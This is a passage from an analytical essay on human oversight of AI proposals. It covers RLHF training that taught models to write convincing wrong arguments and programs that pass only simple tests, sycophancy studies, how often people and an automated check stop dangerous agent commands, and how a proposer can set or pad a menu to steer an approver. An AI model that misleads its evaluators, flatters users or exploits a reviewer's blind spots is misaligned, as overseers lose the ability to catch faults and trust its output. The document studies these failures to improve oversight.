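| Reading, general score | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
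| Reading, task-specific score | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific score, the readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

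Before training, evaluators could often recognize wrong arguments by their contradictions or irrelevant evidence. After training, wrong arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator said they agreed with an argument because of its statistics, which were made up.

Training made the programs harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing. Wrong programs written before training usually failed the first test a student wrote, while those written after it could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The approval score for this task rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The training therefore missed the same faults that the evaluators missed, and the model learned to write wrong programs that pass simple tests.

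For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The dispute over the reading task

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, found serious problems in that study's code. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The approval score never used the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right whether or not the story supported it.

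Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading-task training with the general score. They used a newer model that could handle the full stories, gave the stories to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. So the original model seems to have failed to improve mainly because of the missing text, not because of approval training in general.

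The critics didn't repeat the tests with people, so we don't know whether the new model's remaining wrong answers would also have been more convincing. They didn't retrain the programming model either, but they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the original setup, and that a strict limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the programming result.

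That version includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the story from the task-specific score to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That situation is realistic, but their paper didn't mention it and presented the setup as standard practice.

The critique makes the reading results weak evidence about tasks where annotators can check the answers, but better evidence about tasks where they can't. The arguments misled the evaluators even though they had access to the whole story, which was not available to the approval score. However, the evaluators had only three minutes, and a typical story would take about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

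A shop's annotators would be in a similar position if they compared letters without seeing the returns policy. The manager can check the policy but may not do it for every letter.

### Flattery

A fault that people like is even harder to remove than one they overlook. The best-studied example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or praises a user more than it should.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 11 AI models with people's advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On online forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

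The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that was either flattering or not. Those who talked to the flattering system rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. A 2025 preprint of the paper covers two of the three experiments, and participants in both rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9% higher.

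In the experiments with imagined conflicts, telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't measurably weaken its effect on their judgement, and neither did a neutral, machine-like tone. This suggests that people can't protect themselves just by knowing they are reading AI output.

The manager could run into the same problem. Suppose the manager tells the proposer that the customer probably cracked the table herself, and all four drafts accept this theory. The manager will probably find them sensible, and none will prompt the manager to ask for photographs of the packaging.

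Many of the models in that study are now old, but newer ones may be no better. According to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a 2026 article by the Russian journalist Vladimir Gubailovsky, Stanford researchers found that almost half of the known weaknesses of language models disappear, on average 16 months after a paper first describes them. The newest models hardly ever invent references, for example. But three weaknesses have grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. We would expect this if training mainly removes faults that people notice and dislike, since anyone can look up a reference. But developers may simply have worked harder on references.

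### Does approval training cause flattery?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when approval training makes flattery more common. The size of the effect follows from the RLHF formula given earlier, in which a smaller λ means stronger training. If a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections, training with λ = 1 raises the rate to 40%, and training with λ = 0.5 raises it to 65%. If agreeing replies instead score one point lower, training with λ = 1 reduces the rate to 8%.

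The effect therefore depends on which replies the approval score favours. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N increased, best-of-N filtering made flattery more common on those questions and less common on the others.

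Other evidence suggests that annotators have only a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to analyse three sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

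Before approval training, developers train models to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each training stage, using three measures of flattery. After the imitation stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the flattery they showed after approval training. Approval training increased flattery in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

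The answer may also depend on the kind of flattery. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only learned to predict text moved towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answer when the user merely objected to it, while every version with later training was more likely to drop it. After that training, if the user named an alternative, most models gave up a strongly favoured answer about as readily as a barely favoured one.

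These findings make it unlikely that approval training is the main source of flattery in small open models. Commercial models may differ, but researchers can't check because developers don't publish each stage of training. Even if flattery comes from earlier training, approval training often fails to remove it. The objection to live choice requires only that approval training leave more hidden faults than noticeable ones, whether or not it created them.

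Giving the proposer more information about the manager could make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The proposer can therefore get useful facts from the manager's files but also become more likely to agree with the manager's mistakes.

Training the proposer on the manager's own picks helps it keep up with the manager's changing taste, but also teaches it which faults that manager lets through. Chandna and colleagues say that training on users' feedback, which they distinguish from training on hired annotators' judgements, has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

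### How a chooser can catch more

The size of a shared blind spot can vary. If the manager in the first example caught 50% of hidden faults instead of 10%, about 2.5 faulty letters per hundred would reach customers after training, compared with 4.5.

Training also changes what the manager should look for. Before training, catching another 10% of either kind of fault would have stopped one more faulty letter in every 200 letters. After training, catching another 10% of the hidden faults still stops one in every 200, but catching another 10% of the noticeable ones stops only one in every 4,000. The manager should therefore spend less time on tone and spelling and more time comparing dates and amounts with the shop's records.

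More time should make these faults easier to spot. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read the stories without a time limit, so the questions weren't beyond human ability. But nobody tested whether unhurried readers would also see through the persuasive wrong arguments.

Tools help if they check things people wouldn't think of. In one example from the programming task, a program written after training passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. If the evaluator had drawn four tests at random from a large set like this one, the program would have passed all four only about once in 200 tries.

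Another tool, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, was less successful. Wen and colleagues found that it was almost perfect at identifying bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing with their own model. A tool that finds planted faults may miss the ones that arise in ordinary training.

There is less evidence about expertise. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different skill levels, which they list as a limitation. Experts can probably recognise more faults in their own field, but general experience with AI may not be enough. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery affected participants even after the researchers controlled for familiarity with AI.

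Later outcomes can reveal faults that nobody noticed in the proposal, as happened when reviewers saw the finished work based on the AI research ideas. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using hindsight in training too, by simulating a reply's consequences before anyone rates it. In the shop, the manager could check each month which letters led to a second complaint. This would be too late to help those customers, but the manager would learn what to look for next time.

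The manager can also judge by different criteria from the annotators, and the three sets of comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed suggest that this could matter a lot. One group was visitors to a public website, who voted for the chatbot reply they preferred. Another was annotators recruited from five countries for a project on diverse values. When a user made a moral claim that the AI grader considered wrong, the website visitors favoured agreeable replies by 23.4 points, while the recruited annotators slightly favoured less agreeable ones, by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different conversations, so the instructions and the choice of annotators may not explain the whole difference.

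Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery gets higher ratings when the rater also wrote the request, because they may share any mistake in the request. The paper didn't test this, but if it is right, the shop could have someone other than the manager review letters that depend on the manager's theory of what happened.

Developers can also use stricter criteria during training. In an experiment, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labeled each training example by how strict its evaluator was. Given a label for a strict evaluator, the trained model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for ordinary training. However, the method failed in three of the nine training runs.

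### Faults beyond the chooser's understanding

None of this helps much if the manager couldn't recognise the fault even with unlimited time. Suppose the AI system proposes four versions of a program that pays refunds, and one of them exposes customers' bank details. The manager can't read code, so they are no more likely to choose a safe version than if they picked at random. They are less likely to if the unsafe version is also the quickest to use and they prefer it for that reason.

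The manager can still check some results without understanding the program, such as whether the refunds it reports match the shop's bank statement. But this check wouldn't reveal the exposed bank details, and by the time a thief used them, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

For faults like that, the manager needs a check that doesn't depend on their own judgement, such as a security specialist's review or an automatic test. The comparison models that Wen and colleagues trained on correct answers suggest that such checks are also useful during training. But somebody has to decide what to test for, and a program can pass every test and still have a fault nobody thought of.

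Without such a check, the manager's approval shows only that the program looks acceptable to someone who can't judge its security. The manager can still decide how much to risk on it, for example by letting the program handle only ten customers' refunds at first, or by continuing to pay refunds by hand.

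## The veto over rare bad options

A manager who can't judge a program's security can still veto a letter that admits the shop is liable for an injury. The manager can reject that letter without knowing which of the others is best.

A veto gains nothing on most menus and a lot on a few, whereas choosing among tied drafts gains a little on almost every menu. Suppose one letter in 10,000 admits liability, and each one sent costs the shop £100,000. That averages £10 per complaint, so a manager who stops half of these letters saves £5 per complaint.

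The bell curves in the off-switch game left out this kind of value. For a proposal worth 1 on average with a spread of 0.5, asking a perfectly rational person was worth only 0.004. If the same proposal also carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 100, asking is worth 0.104, about 25 times as much.

When only one of four drafts admits liability, the manager can pick another. The veto matters when all four drafts admit liability, or when the system proposes one action at a time, as coding agents usually do.

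### When a veto pays

A veto does harm when the chooser rejects something good. Its value therefore depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of bad options that the chooser rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good options that the chooser rejects. Compared with accepting everything, a veto pays when

share bad × catch rate × loss > share good × false-rejection rate × cost.

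The loss from accepting a bad option is how much worse it is than the fallback outcome, and the loss from vetoing a good option is how much better it is than the fallback. This is a simple case of Wängberg and colleagues' result for the off-switch game.

Suppose 0.5% of options are bad and the chooser wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. A chooser who rejected 3% of all options at random would also catch 3% of the bad ones. The veto would then be worthwhile only if a bad option did more than 199 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That threshold falls if the chooser catches a larger share of the bad options.

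The manager can use the same reasoning to decide when to reject a particular letter. If sending a bad letter does 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly rejecting a good one, the manager should reject any letter with more than about a 0.1% chance of being bad. Most letters rejected under that policy would have been fine, so a good veto can look overcautious.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

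Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would make most of these decisions instead, and compared the check with human review.

For the comparison, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

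The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check caught the same share throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click.

With 0.5% bad options and 3% false rejections, these catch rates give the following break-even points:

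| Chooser | Catch rate | A bad option must cost at least this many needless rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 119 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 44 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 35 |
| Automated check | 89% | 7 |

The 3% is an assumption, although Claude Code users do reject about 3% of permission prompts overall. The automated check probably makes false rejections less often. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. At that rate, the check would be worth using even if a bad option did slightly less harm than a needless rejection.

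The testers added very little to the automated check. They rejected only six commands that it allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, since the testers caught about 5% of those 116 commands and about 15% of the ones it blocked.

These results may understate what developers do in their own work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Anthropic was also arguing for the automated check when it published the results.

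Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But the two groups of users may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve even more if 99.5% of commands were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more telling because it shows that they don't approve everything. However, a rejected plan may only need a small change, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

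An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, allowing or denying each one. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, a false-rejection rate of about 6%.

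If 0.5% of actions were bad, a veto with these rates would do more good than harm once a bad action was about 20 times as harmful as a needless rejection. But 39% of the actions in the experiment were bad, and the session was short. People probably wouldn't catch 60% of bad actions if only one action in 200 were bad.

### Why people miss rare faults

Psychologists have studied this problem mainly by asking people to search pictures for a target. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that participants in that experiment missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

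Experts have the same difficulty. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Later, six of the radiologists read the same mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed. The frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference between the two settings, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful during normal screening, when they thought patients were waiting for results.

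*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that when targets are rare, people remain about as good at telling them from other things but become much more reluctant to report one. This reluctance may explain why people miss rare bad options. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

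This reluctance lowers both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. It reduces the total number of mistakes, which is sensible unless one missed fault does as much harm as hundreds of needless rejections. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. A manager who approves 100 letters and hears that all 100 were fine may become more reluctant to reject the next one.

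The rarest faults may be the hardest to catch. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players looking for illegal items. The players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The letter that admits liability would be rarer still, at one in 10,000, or 0.01%.

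People also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The measure depends on people's own reports, and searching for letters is duller than most work.

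Developers describe a similar loss of attention when reading commands, though the task differs from searching pictures. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people tend to overstate their care.

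*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action such as deleting data or reading a password file may leave no trace in the code, so careful code review can't make up for a careless approval.

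### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

A fault in a child protection system showed that people can do better than this. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a computer tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A technical fault sometimes made the tool use wrong information about a family, often a zero instead of the recorded value. Most of the resulting scores were nearly right, but some were far off.

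The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated cases with wrongly low scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

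The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, which a worker could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. This was the system's closest equivalent to a proposal with a veto. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the fault had labelled wrongly, compared with 34% of all labelled cases. Refusing a correct label wasn't always a mistake, since what the caller said might show that a visit was unnecessary.

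De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and because they could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs weren't. The researchers couldn't test these explanations, and they wondered whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well. The recalculated scores may slightly exaggerate the workers' skill, because some information about a family had changed since the call.

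The task also differed from approving commands. The workers investigated about 45% of cases, so neither answer could become automatic, while a developer who approves 97% of prompts gets very little practice at saying no.

### What makes a veto work

A veto works better when the chooser has few decisions to make and each one matters. The break-even rule omits the time spent reviewing each option, which can be the largest cost. Suppose reading a letter takes £1 of the manager's time and 0.5% of letters are bad. At a catch rate of 13.6%, stopping one bad letter takes an average of £1,470 of reading, before counting needless rejections. If the manager reads only letters that offer more than £500 or mention an injury, and 5% of those are bad, the figure falls to £147.

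Too many requests can also lead people to give up the veto altogether. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the program not to ask again about a type of command.

Showing the stakes helps direct attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In the experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Showing "this letter promises £4,000" above the text would probably help the manager more than a general warning to be careful.

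General awareness of danger may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, though this may be because they used agents more. Attentive people can also miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checking an agent's work missed silent defects and remained confident.

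Rejecting a letter should also be cheap. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the veto saves money only if a bad letter costs more than 44 times as much as a needless rejection. That threshold is about £880 if the manager has to write a replacement at a cost of £20, but £88 if the manager can ask for another draft at a cost of £2. The manager can then reject a letter on a vague suspicion, which should raise the catch rate.

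Letting people take back an approval may be just as useful. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for a tool among other objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, those without the key missed 31% of the tools, while those with it missed 10%. Many of the misses had come from answering too quickly, not from failing to see the tool. The shop could get a similar benefit by holding each approved letter for a few minutes before sending it.

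An undo key wouldn't prevent every miss. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain misses in radiology, because their participants answered in under three seconds on average and people take much longer in radiology. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

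People struggle to stay alert to rare faults, so it makes sense to screen out the safe options first. Claude Code's automated check does this in stages. It lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. A fast filter then examines the rest and errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flagged. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user to decide.

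A designer could instead send a person everything the fast filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and 93.4% of dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 actions with 50 bad ones, it would flag about 890, including 47 of the bad ones. The person would face a bad action about once in 19 prompts instead of once in 200. Even if the person caught only 13.6% of the bad actions they saw and wrongly rejected 3% of the good ones, the veto would be worthwhile if a bad action did at least about four times as much harm as a needless rejection, compared with 44 times without the filter. The 93.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples.

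Screening doesn't guarantee that the person will decide better. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to a person. The 44 people in this group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no more often than people who had reviewed all 18.

Which cases the person receives may matter more than how many. When Anthropic's check missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A doubtful case like this is worth sending to the user, who knows what they meant. The paid testers didn't have this knowledge, because the projects weren't theirs. Anthropic still advises users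 to review the agent's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious damage.

The chooser can also rule out some actions in advance, and a standing rule still applies when the chooser is tired. Yan had a third group of 35 people set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. When they chose "never", the system blocked every action of that kind. But they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. The shop's manager would do better to forbid letters from admitting liability without a lawyer's approval than to rely on noticing the one letter in 10,000 that does.

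## Who sets the menu and whether its options differ

A manager who can only pick or reject proposals ends up with either an option from the menu or the fallback outcome. The manager can veto a letter that admits liability, but doing so doesn't produce a good letter. How much oversight the choice can add therefore depends on who writes the menu and how much its options differ.

### The power to make the offer

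Suppose the manager thinks the customer with the cracked table should get £100 compensation. If the manager rejects the AI system's letter, the shop automatically sends her a £40 voucher. The system's training favours £200 because annotators liked generous replies, but it also discourages letters that managers reject. The system offers £160. The offer and the voucher are each £60 away from the amount the manager wants, so the manager has no reason to refuse. The manager approves the letter but is no better off than if the shop had sent the voucher.

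The manager wants to give £100, the fallback is a £40 voucher, the proposer favours £200, and the offer is £160. If the menu also had a £120 letter, the manager would choose it and end up £20 from the ideal instead of £60, an improvement of £40. The veto by itself guarantees only that the manager does no worse than the voucher.

Romer and Rosenthal developed this agenda-setter model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) to study votes on public budgets. An official proposes a budget, voters accept or reject it, and the law determines what happens if they reject it. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. The motive may be sincere, as when a school superintendent believes that the community needs better schools.

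The worse the fallback outcome, the more the official can get approved. In the shop, a fallback of £80 would limit the system to offering £120, while a fallback of nothing would let it offer the full £200. Romer and Rosenthal point out that, paradoxically, voters can be better off when the official may raise some tax without asking them. If every tax needs their approval, rejecting the budget leaves them with no schools, so they will accept a very large budget.

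They proposed school budgets in Oregon as a test. School boards there could spend up to a legal limit without a vote, and the limit grew by 6% a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916. Districts therefore had very different fallback outcomes for reasons unrelated to their current spending. If the limit is below what the typical voter wants, the model predicts that a lower limit leads to a higher approved budget, or at least not a lower one.

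The model applies when an AI system's training favours something other than pleasing this manager, such as the annotators' taste or the provider's sales, and the system can predict which offers the manager will accept. A system trained only to please this manager would offer £100, so the model doesn't cover it.

A proposer that is unsure what the chooser will accept has a reason to offer a menu. Suppose an advertising company's AI system proposes how much a shop should spend on adverts each week. The company wants £100, and the shop manager's ideal is either £30 or £70. If the manager rejects the proposal, the shop spends nothing. The system can set a minimum and let the manager choose any amount from there to £100. If the two ideals are equally likely, the company's best minimum is £60. A manager who wants £30 accepts £60, one who wants £70 chooses £70, and the company gets £65 on average.

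If the system is 90% sure that the manager wants £70, the company earns more by offering only £100. A manager who wants £30 will refuse, but one who wants £70 will accept, so the company gets £90 on average instead of £69. A manager who wants £70 now has to pay £100 because the system has become more confident that the manager wants to spend a lot.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden proved a general version of this result in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020). For menus of this form, the chooser gets less freedom when the two sides' interests are more likely to agree. When a veto is a serious risk, the proposer's best menu can include everything between the fallback outcome and its own ideal, and the chooser then often gets exactly what they want. If the proposer knows the chooser's ideal exactly, the model reduces to the agenda-setter model, so being hard to predict gives the manager some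 bargaining power.

The proposer may also control what the chooser knows about the offer, for example by writing the summary above each letter. According to *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), a proposer gains from revealing only part of the information if it expects the chooser's interests to differ enough from its own.

### Padding the menu

One remedy for agenda power is to require the proposer to offer several options. US federal hiring long followed a "rule of three", under which a central office sent each hiring manager three candidates. But a proposer can satisfy such a rule with one acceptable option and two bad ones.

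*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analysed when this matters. The proposer privately sees a pool of workable options and selects from it. The chooser can sometimes evaluate the selection, but at other times can't, like the manager who can't read code. In the paper's main example, each option has a random number x that averages 1. The option is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the chooser, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. A randomly chosen option is therefore worth 1 to the chooser on average, and 86% of options benefit both sides.

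But the proposer prefers options with a high x. If the chooser can never evaluate the options, the proposer offers its favourite, whose x averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K in a pool of K options. The chooser should accept when the pool has three options, where that average is 1.83, but reject when it has four, where the average is 2.08. If the proposer has to show two options and the chooser picks one blindly, the chooser should still accept with up to six options in the pool.

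Larger pools are a problem even if the chooser can sometimes evaluate the options. Suppose the pool has eight options and the chooser can evaluate them a quarter of the time. With a single proposal, the proposer offers something that benefits both sides in 84% of cases, but the chooser accepts only 34% of the time. Requiring two proposals lowers the acceptance rate to about 25%. The proposer can include one good option for a chooser who can tell the difference and one that benefits only the proposer, so a chooser who can't tell should reject both. The chooser still does better on average than with a single proposal, because they can take the good option whenever they recognise it.

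In this example, a chooser who can't evaluate the options should pick one only if the menu includes at least 37% of the pool, assuming the pool is large. For a system that could write 1,000 different programs, that means showing 368 of them. Drawing the menu at random would be more practical. A menu of eight options is worth 1.03 to the chooser when drawn at random, compared with 0.10 when the proposer selects it. The shop could have separate software draw the menu from the system's unfiltered drafts, although that wouldn't help if training had biased all the drafts in the same direction.

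### Why the highest-scoring options make a poor menu

A proposer with no competing aim can still produce a poor menu by showing the options with the highest approval scores. Suppose the system thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager wants to keep this customer and a 40% chance that the manager wants to settle the complaint cheaply. It has three letters:

| Letter offers | Worth if the manager wants to keep the customer | Worth if the manager wants a cheap settlement | Average |
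|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement next week | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Replacement in three weeks | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Partial refund | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |

As in Kreps's model, a menu's value is the worth of its best option, averaged over the different things the chooser might want. The two highest-scoring letters both offer a replacement. Either kind of manager would choose the faster one, so a menu of these two letters is worth 7.2, the same as the faster replacement alone. Swapping the slower replacement for the partial refund raises the menu's value to 9.6, although the refund has the lowest score.

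The system also learns more from the better menu. Everyone chooses the same way between two replacements, so the system learns nothing from that choice. The choice between a replacement and a refund reveals what the manager wants. If the manager wants the same thing next time, a single letter will be worth 9.6 on average.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, proved that if people always pick the option they like best, the menu with the highest expected value is also the most informative question with that number of options. A designer can therefore use the same menu to help the manager now and to learn about the manager for later.

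The proof starts with any set of options used as a question and builds a new menu from the options the system should recommend after each possible answer. Someone who chooses freely from this menu does at least as well as someone who receives the recommendation that follows from their answer, so no question can beat the best menu. A set of options is also worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a menu, because the system can recommend whatever the person picked. The theorem covers one question followed by one recommendation, and a long series of questions might call for a different plan.

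Viappiani and Boutilier also found that the highest-scoring options are the best menu for someone who picks at random. According to the redundancy argument, the manager might as well pick at random. A system that shows its top four drafts can make this true, because even an attentive manager may have nothing to decide.

A better method is to start with the highest-scoring letter and keep adding whichever letter raises the menu's value most. In the example, the partial refund adds 2.4 and the slower replacement adds nothing. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, when people choose without error, each letter adds less as the menu grows, which guarantees that this method comes reasonably close to the best menu. But the method requires an estimate of what different managers might want, which a single approval score doesn't provide.

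The highest-scoring options can still be good enough. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, a study of video recommendations at YouTube, that showing the top-scoring items works well in practice, although they have no theoretical guarantee for it. One reason may be that YouTube learns a lot about people from what they watch. If the shop's system were 95% sure that the manager wanted to keep the customer, the two replacement letters would be worth 9.65 and the better menu 9.95, a difference of only 0.3.

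### Do AI systems offer different options?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

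*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026), a reanalysis, argues that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

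Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from paid participants, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also had an AI model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used a river. Someone who drew four of these at random would get four rivers about half the time. Other requests may produce more variety, since time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

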